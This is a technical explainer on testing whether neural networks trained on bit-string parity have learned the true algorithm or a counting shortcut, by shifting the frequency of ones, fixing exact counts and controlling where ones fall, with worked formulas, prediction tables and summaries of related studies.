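# Changing the frequency of ones at test time to tell a learned algorithm from a shortcut

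## What the test is for

Changing the frequency of ones at test time is a way to find out which rule a neural network has learned from strings of zeros and ones. An experimenter trains the network on random strings, then tests it on strings of the same length in which ones are rarer or more common than in training. The correct answer for any given string stays the same, so a network that has learned the correct rule for all strings should score as well as before. A large drop in accuracy means that the network has learned something narrower.

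The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, to compute the parity of 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The transformers were almost always right on new strings of that kind, but their accuracy fell sharply on 40-bit strings in which only about a tenth of the bits were ones. A recurrent network, an older design, had learned the same task and kept perfect accuracy at every frequency of ones tested, from 5% to 95%. Accuracy on new strings from the training source, the usual measure, had barely differed between the two.

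### Parity and bit frequency

The string 01101001 contains four ones, so its parity is even. Reading from left to right and changing the answer at every 1 gives the same result without counting: even, odd, even, even, odd, odd, odd, even. In *Thinking Fast with Transformers*, Liu, Ash and colleagues compare this to a switch that starts in the off position, where each symbol either toggles it or leaves it alone.

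Parity is a demanding task because flipping any single bit changes the answer. When ones and zeros are equally likely, someone who knows 39 of the 40 bits can still do no better than chance. A network with near-perfect accuracy must therefore be using the whole string somehow.

The bit frequency p is the probability that each input bit is 1, with bits drawn independently. A particular string of n bits with k ones has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. At p = 0.5, all strings of the same length are equally likely, and the number of ones in a 40-bit string averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. At p = 0.1, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.9.

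Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1 is a distribution shift, meaning that the test inputs come from a different probability distribution than the training inputs. Statisticians call this kind covariate shift, because the frequency of the inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same. A test is in-distribution if its inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The out-of-distribution inputs here could still appear in training, since every 40-bit string, including the string of forty zeros, has some chance of appearing at p = 0.5. But strings with very few ones are so rare as a group that a network can do badly on all of them with almost no effect on its training score.

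Liu and colleagues also tested on longer strings, which is another common out-of-distribution test. Longer strings bring both larger counts and positions that did not occur in training, so a failure could come from either. Changing p at a fixed length leaves the positions unchanged.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a single state, a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) write the update as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the same function f computes each new state from only the old state and the current symbol. Parity needs just two states, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number. After training on short strings, their recurrent network gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

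The recurrent design does not guarantee this. Van Rossem and Saxe found that early in training, the network kept a separate state for each sequence it had read, so the states in effect formed a large branching tree fitted to the training data. The network generalised to all lengths only when those states merged into a small finite set.

A transformer has no running state of this kind. It has a fixed number of layers, eight in the parity models of Liu and colleagues. In each layer, an operation called attention computes weighted averages for every position, using the information at that position and earlier ones. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a 40-bit string gets eight rounds of computation. That is too few to apply the one-symbol update forty times in a row, so the transformer has to compute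 the parity another way. Counting the ones is an obvious candidate, because an average with equal weights gives the share of ones so far. Liu and colleagues suspected that their transformers counted the ones and had learned which counts are odd only for the counts common in training.

Transformers can represent the correct rule. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved that one layer is too few to compute parity in general, but they also constructed a four-layer transformer that does, using ordinary attention and no unrealistic assumptions about how the network encodes positions. The frequency test probes only the solution that training happened to produce.

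### Why a held-out test misses the difference

The usual check on a trained network is a held-out test, which measures its accuracy on fresh inputs from the training distribution. If two rules disagree only on some set D of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most the probability that a test input falls in D. So if D is rare under the training distribution, the two rules will score almost the same, however badly one of them does on D.

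For 40-bit parity, an invented rule that is correct when a string has 10 to 30 ones and guesses at random otherwise is hard to distinguish from the correct rule at p = 0.5. Only about 0.07% of strings fall outside that range, so the invented rule scores 99.97%. A held-out set of 2,048 strings, the size Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, would contain one or two such strings, and the rule would have a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. At p = 0.1, 99.5% of strings have fewer than 10 ones, and the same rule scores 50.3%.

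A much bigger held-out set would partly solve the problem. A million strings at p = 0.5 would include about 680 outside the range, and sorting the errors by number of ones would make the pattern clear. But strings with exactly four ones occur only about once in 12 million draws. Changing p produces enough of them with far fewer draws.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, they found that choices as arbitrary as the random seed (which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data) could change performance on other inputs without changing the held-out score. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad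 (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, in-distribution accuracy does not show which model will do best out of distribution.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and correct nesting, or had neither. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two totals. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal totals and bad nesting. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings and another rejected most of them. For networks with two or three layers, the outcome depended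 partly on the random seed.

Li and colleagues had removed every string on which the two rules disagree, so nothing in their training data favoured nesting over totals. Parity differs because random bit strings do contain cases that distinguish the correct rule from the shortcut, though very few. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, give some reason to doubt that such cases are enough to push a network towards the correct rule. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on small logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and if-then rules. They generated the puzzles in two ways. One method drew the facts and rules first and worked out the answers from them. The other fixed the true and false statements first and then drew rules to fit. Each method could produce every puzzle in the space,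 and the laws of logic are the same for both.

BERT did very well on the kind of puzzle it had trained on and often badly on the other. After training on answers-first puzzles, it scored 99.9% on new ones that needed two steps of reasoning, but 53.0% on two-step rules-first puzzles. BERT had the capacity to solve both kinds, since Zhang and colleagues had set its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle in the space. Training on both kinds did not help much. A network trained this way still dropped from 95.6% to 55.2% on six-step puzzles when the researchers slightly changed one of the sampling methods. They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason and was relying on statistical regularities, for instance that a statement is more likely to follow when a puzzle contains many rules.

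That conclusion is a little too sweeping for some of the paper's own figures. The network with rules-first training scored 99.8% on answers-first puzzles that needed one step or none, and its accuracy fell to 57.3% only at six steps. Whatever it had learned carried over to the easy puzzles, which a single verdict on whether it generalises would have hidden.

### Why stored strings are not the explanation

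Memorising the training examples can't explain why a network does well on familiar 40-bit parity data and badly elsewhere, though it is usually the first suspicion. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, and Liu and colleagues trained on between 600,000 and 5 million, depending on the task, drawing new ones for every step. Even 5 million is only about one in 220,000 of the possible strings. If a network had stored all of them and nothing else, a stored string would appear about once in every hundred held-out sets of 2,048, and the network would be guessing on the rest.

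Memorization could still partly work, because the networks in these experiments had to give the parity of the string so far at every position, and short openings do repeat. Five million random strings cover nearly every possible opening of 20 bits. A perfect table of all the openings seen in training would be right for roughly the first half of each string and at chance for most of the rest. Its accuracy would average about 78% over all positions, far below what the transformers achieved.

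The pattern of failure also counts against memorisation. At p = 0.5, any particular string with four ones is as likely to be in the training data as any particular string with twenty. A table of stored strings, or of stored openings, would therefore be equally accurate at every bit frequency. The transformers' accuracy instead fell as p moved away from 0.5, so they had learned something that works on unseen strings, provided the strings have a familiar number of ones.

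A network may follow different rules on different inputs, so it is useful to ask which rule it learned and on which inputs that rule holds. Li and colleagues found a small group of their parentheses networks that judged the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. These networks cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples and would have sharply lowered their held-out scores. They seem to have learned the crude rule early in training, suppressed it on familiar inputs, and fallen back on it elsewhere.

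### The procedure

For any task on bit strings, the test goes through five steps.

1. State the rival solutions, and for each one the pattern of right and wrong answers it would produce. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, are a good model here. They studied language models that had learned to follow a sequence of rearrangements of objects, and set out four candidate algorithms along with the measurements that each should yield. The models turned out to use two of the four. One of those two had no precedent that the experimenters knew of in earlier theory, so the list should stay open.

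2. Build inputs that separate the rivals. For parity these are strings whose number of ones was rare in training, at the training length. If two candidate solutions give the same answers at every value of p, changing p is no use for telling them apart and the experimenter needs different inputs.

3. Score the answers against baselines. Fifty per cent is the obvious one for a yes-or-no task, but always giving the same answer can beat it if a change in p makes one answer more common. A recurrent network with the same training data is a useful comparison too, and so are several seeds of the network under study.

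4. Interpret the pattern of errors, and not only the size of the drop. Errors that increase as the count of ones moves away from 20 fit a network that counts. Errors spread evenly over all counts would need some other explanation.

5. Confirm the interpretation by other means, either by examining the network's internal computation or by changing its training in a way that should remove the suspected fault. Liu and colleagues did the latter. Their transformers did worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many, which was odd, since every long string begins with a stretch in which the count is still low. They guessed that the networks had come to associate low counts with early positions. When they retrained with randomly shifted position numbers, accuracy on strings with few ones improved significantly.

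## Writing down the rival solutions first

Some changes to the inputs cannot separate the rival solutions. For instance, shuffling the bits within each string changes neither the number of ones nor the parity, so a network that counts and a network that updates a running parity would both stay correct.

The experimenter should write down the candidate explanations before the test, because almost any drop in accuracy has several. Suppose a network trained to compute the parity of 40-bit strings at p = 0.5 fails at p = 0.1. It may have learned nothing reliable about small counts, or it may lose track of the parity across the long runs of zeros that strings with few ones contain. Strings with twenty ones in a single block would distinguish these explanations, because their count is ordinary but they always contain a run of at least ten zeros. An experimenter who has listed both explanations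 beforehand will know to include such strings.

### Three ways to compute parity

The string 01101001, which has four ones, can illustrate three different solutions. Here xₜ is the bit at position t, and qₜ is the parity of the first t bits, with 0 for even and 1 for odd.

The step-by-step solution starts from q₀ = 0 and applies the same rule at each position: qₜ = qₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This takes eight updates, each of which needs the result of the one before. The rule has only four cases (two parities times two bits), and a random 40-bit string at p = 0.5 contains each about ten times. No case depends on how many ones came earlier, so a network that has learned the rule should be right at any bit frequency.

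The counting solution replaces the chain of updates with one sum, qₜ = (x₁ + … + xₜ) mod 2, where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. Attention with equal weights supplies something close to this sum, the share of ones so far, in a single round:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
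| Share of ones | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| Parity | even | odd | even | even | odd | odd | odd | even |

The share of ones alone does not determine the parity, because a share of 1/2 means an odd count at positions 2 and 6 but an even count at positions 4 and 8. The network has to combine the share with the position to recover the count. Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a hand-built network by putting a dummy symbol in front of the string. At every position the dummy absorbs just enough attention to leave each real bit a weight of 1/(2T), where T is the length of the string, so the output is the count divided by 2T. The outputs for neighbouring counts then differ by only 1/(2T), but telling them apart does not take much precision. In a similar construction, *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) recovers the parity of a count with a number of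 bits of precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length. The feed-forward layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then turns the count into "odd" or "even".

The tree solution combines neighbouring pieces. It splits 01101001 into the pairs 01, 10, 10 and 01, which all have odd parity. Two odd pieces make an even one, so 0110 and 1001 are both even, and so is the whole string. Eight bits take three levels, and T bits take about log₂ T, so a 40-bit string takes six. To give an answer at every position, the tree solution first combines each bit with the one before it, then combines each result with the one two places back, then four places back, and so on, doubling the number of bits covered at each level.

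Each combination in the tree is also an XOR with four cases, and at p = 0.5 all four are equally common at every level. At p = 0.1, pairs of bits are odd only 18% of the time and blocks of sixteen are odd 49% of the time, but the network has already seen every case. The tree should therefore pass a frequency sweep (a series of test sets that differ only in p), as the step-by-step solution does. Good accuracy at every p would not show which of the two solutions a network had learned.

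This matters because trained networks do learn tree-like procedures. In their study of rearranged objects, Li and colleagues found that some language models combined neighbouring rearrangements in this way. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, which is easier to compute, and then used a tree-like procedure for the rest. The method a model learned varied between training runs.

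Li and colleagues could tell such cases apart with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given quantity from the network's internal activity. After l layers, a probe should find the finished answer at about 2ˡ positions if the network uses a tree, but at only about l positions if it works step by step, using one layer per symbol.

### A table with missing entries

Computing whether a count is odd or even is awkward for an ordinary feed-forward layer. The standard unit in such a layer is the ReLU, r(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and a rising straight line after it. A sum of ReLUs is therefore made of straight segments, and to alternate between odd and even it has to bend about once for each possible count.

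Liu and colleagues build the required function from one bump per count. With the counts rescaled to lie one apart, the bump for count k is

ψₖ(c) = r(4(c − k) + 2) − r(4(c − k) + 1) − r(4(c − k) − 1) + r(4(c − k) − 2).

ψₖ(c) equals 1 when c is within 0.25 of k and 0 when c is more than 0.5 away from k. The layer then outputs a₀ψ₀(c) + a₁ψ₁(c) + … + a_Tψ_T(c), with aₖ = 1 for odd k and aₖ = 0 for even k. This is a lookup table that stores one entry, aₖ, for each count. A 40-bit string has 41 possible counts, so at four units per count the layer needs 164 units.

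Training on a string with twenty ones can correct only the entry a₂₀ in such a table, because every bump except ψ₂₀ is zero for that string. A million random 40-bit strings at p = 0.5 include about 125,000 with exactly twenty ones, about 70 with eight and three or four with six. The chance that at least one has exactly four is about 8%. If the network were trained only on whole strings, a₄ would probably keep its initial value.

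Trained networks may not contain such tidy bumps. A ReLU is active on one whole side of its bend, so training at one count also shifts the output at others. This does not help much, because a chain of segments is straight after its last bend, so it cannot alternate there.

If the network uses a table of this kind, its answer depends only on the count, so it must be right on every string with exactly four ones or wrong on all of them. Accuracy near 50% should appear only as an average over neighbouring counts or several seeds. If a single network scored 70% at one exact count, its answers would depend on more than the count.

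"It counts" is also too vague a hypothesis when the network has to give the parity so far at every position, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. A count of four is then common in training, since 27% of random strings have exactly four ones in their first eight bits. If the network uses the same table at all positions, the entry for four is well trained. The network should then handle strings at p = 0.1 and fail only on strings at high p, with more than about 30 ones. But if it reads the answer from the share of ones together with the position, it needs a separate entry for four ones at position 40, a combination that almost never occurs in training. Accuracy should then fall on both sides of p = 0.5. The benefit of randomly shifted position numbers, described earlier, suggests that the entries are tied to position.

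Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, show that the ReLU itself causes the difficulty. They studied two-layer networks that receive only the count of each symbol. For parity, a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before the ReLU is applied) needs at least (m − 2)/4 hidden units to be right on all strings of length m. No such network, however wide, can be right on all strings of two lengths if one length is even and the other odd. This is because multiplying the network's input by a positive constant multiplies all its output scores by the same constant and leaves the top answer unchanged. A string of forty ones and a string of forty-one ones therefore get the same answer, although 40 is even and 41 is odd.

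A periodic function removes the need for a table. The value of cos(πc) is 1 for every even c and −1 for every odd c, so one unit covers all counts, including those that never occurred in training. Huang and Li proved that two sine units with bias terms are enough to compute sums modulo any number, at all lengths. In their experiments, sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the training lengths, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

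Sine units do not guarantee success, though. If its frequency can be chosen freely, a single sine unit can fit any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers, so training could still settle on a wrong frequency that fits the training counts. In any case, most current networks use ReLU or its smoothed relative GELU, neither of which is periodic.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Counting and the tree both save time by avoiding the long chain of updates. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut and define it for any machine that reads symbols σ₁, σ₂, … one at a time and moves among a finite set of states by a fixed rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). A set of networks, one for each length T, is a shortcut if each network outputs the correct states for every input of its length and the depth is o(T), meaning that depth divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows. "Depth shortcut" is a clearer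 name for this.

The definition also includes uninteresting cases, such as a shallow network that stores the answers to all 2ᵀ strings. Liu and colleagues therefore look for depth shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a polynomial in the string length and the numbers of states and symbols, and they prove four results about them.

First, every machine of this kind has a depth shortcut with about log₂ T layers. It uses the same tree as parity, but in general each piece has to carry a list of where it would send each possible starting state, instead of just its parity.

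Second, for a large class of machines, the "solvable" ones, the number of layers needed depends on the number of states but not on T. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks a machine down into simple parts, somewhat like factorising a whole number. For solvable machines, the parts are memory cells and counters that wrap around, such as parity. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular road with four places, where each instruction is either "drive" or "U-turn". Two sums are enough to find the car's direction and place. The parity of the U-turns so far gives its direction. Adding up the drives, each with a plus or minus sign for the direction at that point, and taking the remainder after division by four gives its place.

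Third, two layers are enough to track a walker on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line. Fourth, machines outside the solvable class have no shortcut with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of parallel circuits that theorists expect to be different, are equal. The smallest such machine has 60 states.

Parity is among the easiest cases, since one layer can count the ones and look up the answer in a complete table. The table is the only part of the general fixed-depth construction that has to get wider as T grows, and Liu and colleagues note that periodic units would remove that requirement.

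Most writing on machine learning uses "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, as defined in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). This kind of defect is a statistical shortcut, which differs from a depth shortcut because a depth shortcut is by definition correct on every input.

Both senses of "shortcut" apply when training leaves a depth shortcut unfinished. A counting network is always right if its table is complete, but if only the entries for common counts are good, it does well on familiar data and badly elsewhere, as Geirhos and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues also make this connection, and trace the weakness to the intermediate count that the network computes. The tree also has few layers but doesn't compute a count, so having few layers does not by itself imply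 failure at unusual bit frequencies.

Cruder statistical shortcuts, such as ignoring one bit of the string, fail when training is at p = 0.5. With training at p = 0.1, the ignored bit is usually 0, so such a rule would be right 90% of the time and would have to be on the list of candidates.

### What transformers can represent and what they learn

A transformer can represent parity if some setting of its weights computes it. Whether training will reach such a setting is a separate question, and recent theoretical results on the two questions are very different.

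The one-layer counting network of Liu and colleagues computes parity, but it needs a wider feed-forward layer for every increase in length. It is therefore consistent with the proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity at all lengths. The proof relies on sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to a string that would change the answer. Parity on n bits has sensitivity n on every string. For a one-layer transformer of fixed size, the average sensitivity over all strings grows only about as fast as √n, so the transformer cannot compute parity once n is large enough.

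Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a two-layer transformer can compute parity, but its position signals have to be reset for each input length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed that dependence with a three-layer transformer in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025). Their later four-layer design with Wałęga also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

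The four-layer design is a counting solution that keeps no table of counts in its feed-forward layers. Its attention concentrates on the position whose number equals the count of ones. For a string with four ones, that is position 4, whose position signal includes a marker for "even". (The full design first splits the string into several interleaved parts and finds the parity of each this way.) So a counting transformer of fixed size can be right at every count, and the missing entries come from training.

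These results depend on how the model is set up. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists the choices that matter, including the type of attention, the numerical precision, the position signals and whether the model may write out intermediate steps. For example, if each attention head can attend to only one position, no fixed number of layers is enough to compute parity.

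The outlook for learning is worse. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that if a transformer's weights are drawn at random, then with probability 1, every sufficiently large input length has some strings on which no single-bit change alters the transformer's answer. Parity has no such strings, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it on long inputs. The transformers they trained on parity also failed to match its pattern of sensitivity to single-bit changes, while those trained on majority (whether more than half the bits are ones) learned it reliably.

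Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports for strings of ordinary length. The same theorem covers the task of reporting a string's first bit, which they found transformers learn well at moderate lengths. The theorem is a reason to expect trouble with parity at some string length, but it does not determine what happens at 40 bits.

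*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the difficulty to the lookup table. A function whose output flips with every additional one has high curvature, and the paper argues that this should make the training error change sharply with small changes in the weights. Good solutions would then occupy only small regions of weight space.

A scratchpad, where the model writes out intermediate results and reads them back before it answers, changes the task. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent. It could learn directly whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same, but it could solve parity only with a scratchpad. Comparing two symbols amounts to an XOR, so a model that writes down each result and compares it with the next bit is carrying out the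 step-by-step solution.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that transformers with written steps could track the state of much larger machines on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. For transformers without written steps, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) predicts good learning on long inputs only for machines that very simple circuits can simulate, which excludes parity.

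For these reasons, the candidates should include imperfect versions of each solution as well as the correct ones. A transformer can still score nearly 100% on fresh strings at p = 0.5, as those of Liu and colleagues did.

### The predictions

The table below assumes that the network was trained on 40-bit strings at p = 0.5 and had to give an answer at every position. Only the answer at the last position is scored. The limits of 10 and 30 ones are rough because they depend on the amount of training. The predictions for length also assume that the network can handle position numbers that were not in its training data, which often fails for reasons unrelated to parity.

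A frequency sweep should expose either kind of lookup table, but it cannot distinguish the step-by-step solution, the tree and counting with a periodic function from one another. Testing only at low p would also fail to distinguish a table tied to position from a network that loses track over long runs of zeros. Testing at high p, or on strings with all their ones in one block, would tell these two apart.

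| Candidate | Internal quantity | Change of frequency | Exact count of ones, placed at random | Twenty ones in one block | Longer strings at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Parity so far | No change | No change | No change | No change in a recurrent network or with a scratchpad |
| Step by step, losing track over long runs of zeros | Parity so far, held unreliably | Falls at low p only | Falls when ones are few | Falls | Little change, as typical runs hardly lengthen |
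| Tree | Parity of neighbouring blocks | No change | No change | No change | No change up to 64 bits with six levels, then chance |
| Counting, one table for all positions | Number of ones | Falls at high p only | Right up to about 30 ones, unreliable above | No change | Falls once counts pass about 30 |
| Counting, separate entries for each position | Share of ones and position | Falls at both low and high p | Right from about 10 to 30 ones, unreliable outside | No change at the last position, errors at earlier ones | Falls at once |
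| Counting with a periodic function | Number of ones | No change | No change | No change | No change |

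## Building the test inputs and scoring the answers

The candidate solutions to parity differ in how they respond to a change in the frequency of ones, an unusual number of ones, and an unusual arrangement of ones, so an experimenter needs a set of test strings for each of these three cases. A short program can generate the strings and compute the correct answers. Scoring takes more care, partly because the accuracy a network can reach by guessing also depends on p.

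### Three sets of strings

In a frequency sweep, the experimenter generates a test set at each of several values of p. Liu and colleagues used nineteen values, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A sweep is the quickest way to find out whether accuracy depends on bit frequency, but it is a poor way to find out why, because lowering p makes ones rarer and also lengthens the runs of zeros.

A fixed-count test sets the number of ones exactly. The experimenter writes down k ones and 40 − k zeros, shuffles them, and repeats this many times for each k from 0 to 40. This makes all C(40, k) arrangements equally likely, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The result is a(k), the accuracy on strings with k ones. Liu and colleagues ran such a test to check their suspicion that their transformers were counting. The test separates strings with eleven ones from strings with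 twelve, which a sweep mixes together. But the count is still correlated with the run lengths. When four ones are placed at random in a 40-bit string, the longest run of zeros averages about 17.

Controlling where the ones go breaks that link. Four ones at positions 8, 16, 24 and 32 leave no run of zeros longer than eight, while four ones in a single block leave at least one run of 18 or more. About one in 15 training strings at p = 0.5 contains a run of eight or more zeros, but only about one in 22,000 contains a run of 18 or more.

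Suppose a network was trained to give the parity at every position, and the experimenter scores its answer at position 40. A counting network with separate table entries for each position should be unreliable on both arrangements, and one with a single table for all positions should pass both. A step-by-step network that loses track over long runs should fail only on the block.

### Why the length stays fixed

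Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, show that a change of length can easily mislead. ALTA is a programming language whose programs compile into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers know exactly which algorithm each network follows. They wrote three programs for parity. One adds up all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd or even. The other two go through the string one position per layer. One of these finds the neighbouring bit by its absolute position, and the other by its relative position ("one to the left").

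All three programs were perfect as written. Shaw and colleagues then removed every part of each program that a training set of strings of up to 20 bits would never use, and tested the rest on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They plotted accuracy against both length and number of ones. The counting program still handled longer strings with up to 20 ones but failed on strings with more. The step-by-step program with absolute positions still had its complete rule for updating the parity, but it failed on all longer strings because it had no entries for positions after the twentieth. The version with relative positions passed every test.

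Accuracy plotted against length alone would decline for both the counting program and the program that uses absolute positions, but for unrelated reasons. At the training length, only the counting program can run out of entries.

Networks with a known algorithm are also useful as controls. Before drawing conclusions about a trained network, an experimenter can run the same test strings through two hand-built networks, one that counts but has some entries missing and one that works step by step, to check that the test distinguishes them. Shaw and colleagues made this comparison directly and found that transformers with ordinary training behaved much like the counting network with missing entries.

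### How often each count occurs in training

Coverage is how often a value that the network computes internally, such as the count of ones, came up in training. For 40-bit strings at p = 0.5, the mean count is 20 and the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.16, so four ones is about five standard deviations below the mean. Of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings, 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 = 102,091 have four ones or fewer, which is one in 10.8 million.

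A training set of 5 million strings would contain 0.46 such strings on average, so most would contain none. The table compares this coverage with that of a modest test set at p = 0.1.

| Ones in the string | Expected number in 5 million training strings, p = 0.5 | Expected number in 2,048 test strings, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 292 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 422 |
| 6 | 17 | 219 |
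| 8 | 350 | 54 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 7 |
| 12 | 25,000 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 627,000 | Almost 0 |

These figures are for whole strings. If the network has to give an answer at every position in training, the relevant number may be how many training strings have a given count at a given position. Among 5 million training strings, the expected number with exactly four ones is about 23,000 in the first 20 bits, about 130 in the first 30, and 0.4 in all 40. An experimenter can put four ones among the first eight bits, follow them with zeros, and look for the position at which the answers become unreliable. A table with separate entries for each position should start to fail somewhere after position 30, where training examples become scarce.

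Coverage depends on how the experimenter samples the training data, and the sampling need not involve a bit frequency. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) used a parity training set of 100,000 strings, with roughly the same number of strings for each number of ones. If the strings have up to 20 bits, that is close to 5,000 for each possible count. By contrast, 100,000 random 20-bit strings at p = 0.5 would probably not include the string of twenty zeros. After training with even coverage, a counting network would have learned the right answer for every count, so it could pass a frequency sweep at the training length, and a pass would not be evidence against counting.

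### Rare strings and excluded strings

At p = 0.5, strings with eight ones are rare, and strings with two ones are possible but in practice absent. An experimenter can also exclude some strings from training on purpose. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, 2023) studies this case. In its most extreme form, described in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), the network trains on every input in one part of the set of possible inputs and is tested on the rest.

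What a failure means depends on whether the test strings were rare in training or absent. If strings with eight ones are rare, a network that gets them wrong has a slightly higher average training loss than one that follows the correct rule, so more training could in principle correct it. If those strings never occur, both networks fit the training data equally well, as in the parentheses experiment described earlier, and a network's answers on the excluded strings depend on which rules it tends to learn by default.

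Abbe found a tendency of this kind for functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. With bits written as +1 and −1, parity is the product of the bits, and the degree of a function is the largest number of different bits multiplied together in any one term. Several kinds of network, including some transformers, learned the lowest-degree rule that fitted the training data. For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁x₂ but x₁ is +1 in every training string. The simpler rule "answer x₂" is then right throughout training, but wrong on every test string in which x₁ is −1. Parity of all 40 bits depends on many more bits than the functions Abbe studied, so this result is only a rough guide here.

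For 40-bit parity, discarding every training string with fewer than 12 or more than 28 ones removes only 0.64% of the training data. Any failure outside that range is then a failure to extrapolate, because the model trained on no examples from there.

The filter works less well if the network has to answer at every position. A string with twelve ones has a running count of four partway through, so filtering by the total removes small counts only at late positions. The safest practice is to report, alongside the accuracy, the number of training examples for each count, broken down by position if the network answers at every one. Readers can then see whether an error at eight ones came after 350 training examples with that count or after none.

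### From accuracy by count to the sweep

The strings in a frequency sweep that have k ones form a fixed-count test. Every string with k ones has the same probability, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, wherever the ones are, so all arrangements are equally likely whatever the value of p. The network's average accuracy on these strings is therefore exactly a(k).

The number of arrangements is C(n, k), so the probability of getting k ones is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The overall accuracy at bit frequency p is the average of a(k) with these probabilities as weights:

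A(p) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ a(k), summing over k from 0 to n.

Changing p changes only the weights. Forty-one numbers, a(0) to a(40), fix the whole sweep.

A hypothetical network is always right on strings with 12 to 28 ones and guesses at random on all others. If W(p) is the probability that a string's number of ones is in that range, the formula reduces to A(p) = ½ + ½W(p).

| Bit frequency p | Mean count | Strings with 12 to 28 ones | Accuracy A(p) |
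|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 93% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 9% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.04% | 50% |

The network's accuracy drops from 100% to 50% when the number of ones falls from twelve to eleven. The sweep shows a smooth decline from p = 0.4 to p = 0.2, as if the network were gradually becoming less reliable, because it averages scores over strings with different counts. At p = 0.3, the standard deviation of the count is 2.9, so strings on both sides of the drop are common, and the 78% accuracy is an average over them, not the network's accuracy on any particular count.

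In principle, the experimenter could recover every a(k) from exact values of A(p) at 41 different frequencies, because A(p) is a polynomial in p of degree at most 40. In practice, a sweep with nineteen frequencies gives too few equations, and the sweep smooths the curve so heavily that small sampling errors in A(p) would become huge errors in a(k). It is much easier to run the fixed-count test or to sort the sweep's strings by their number of ones.

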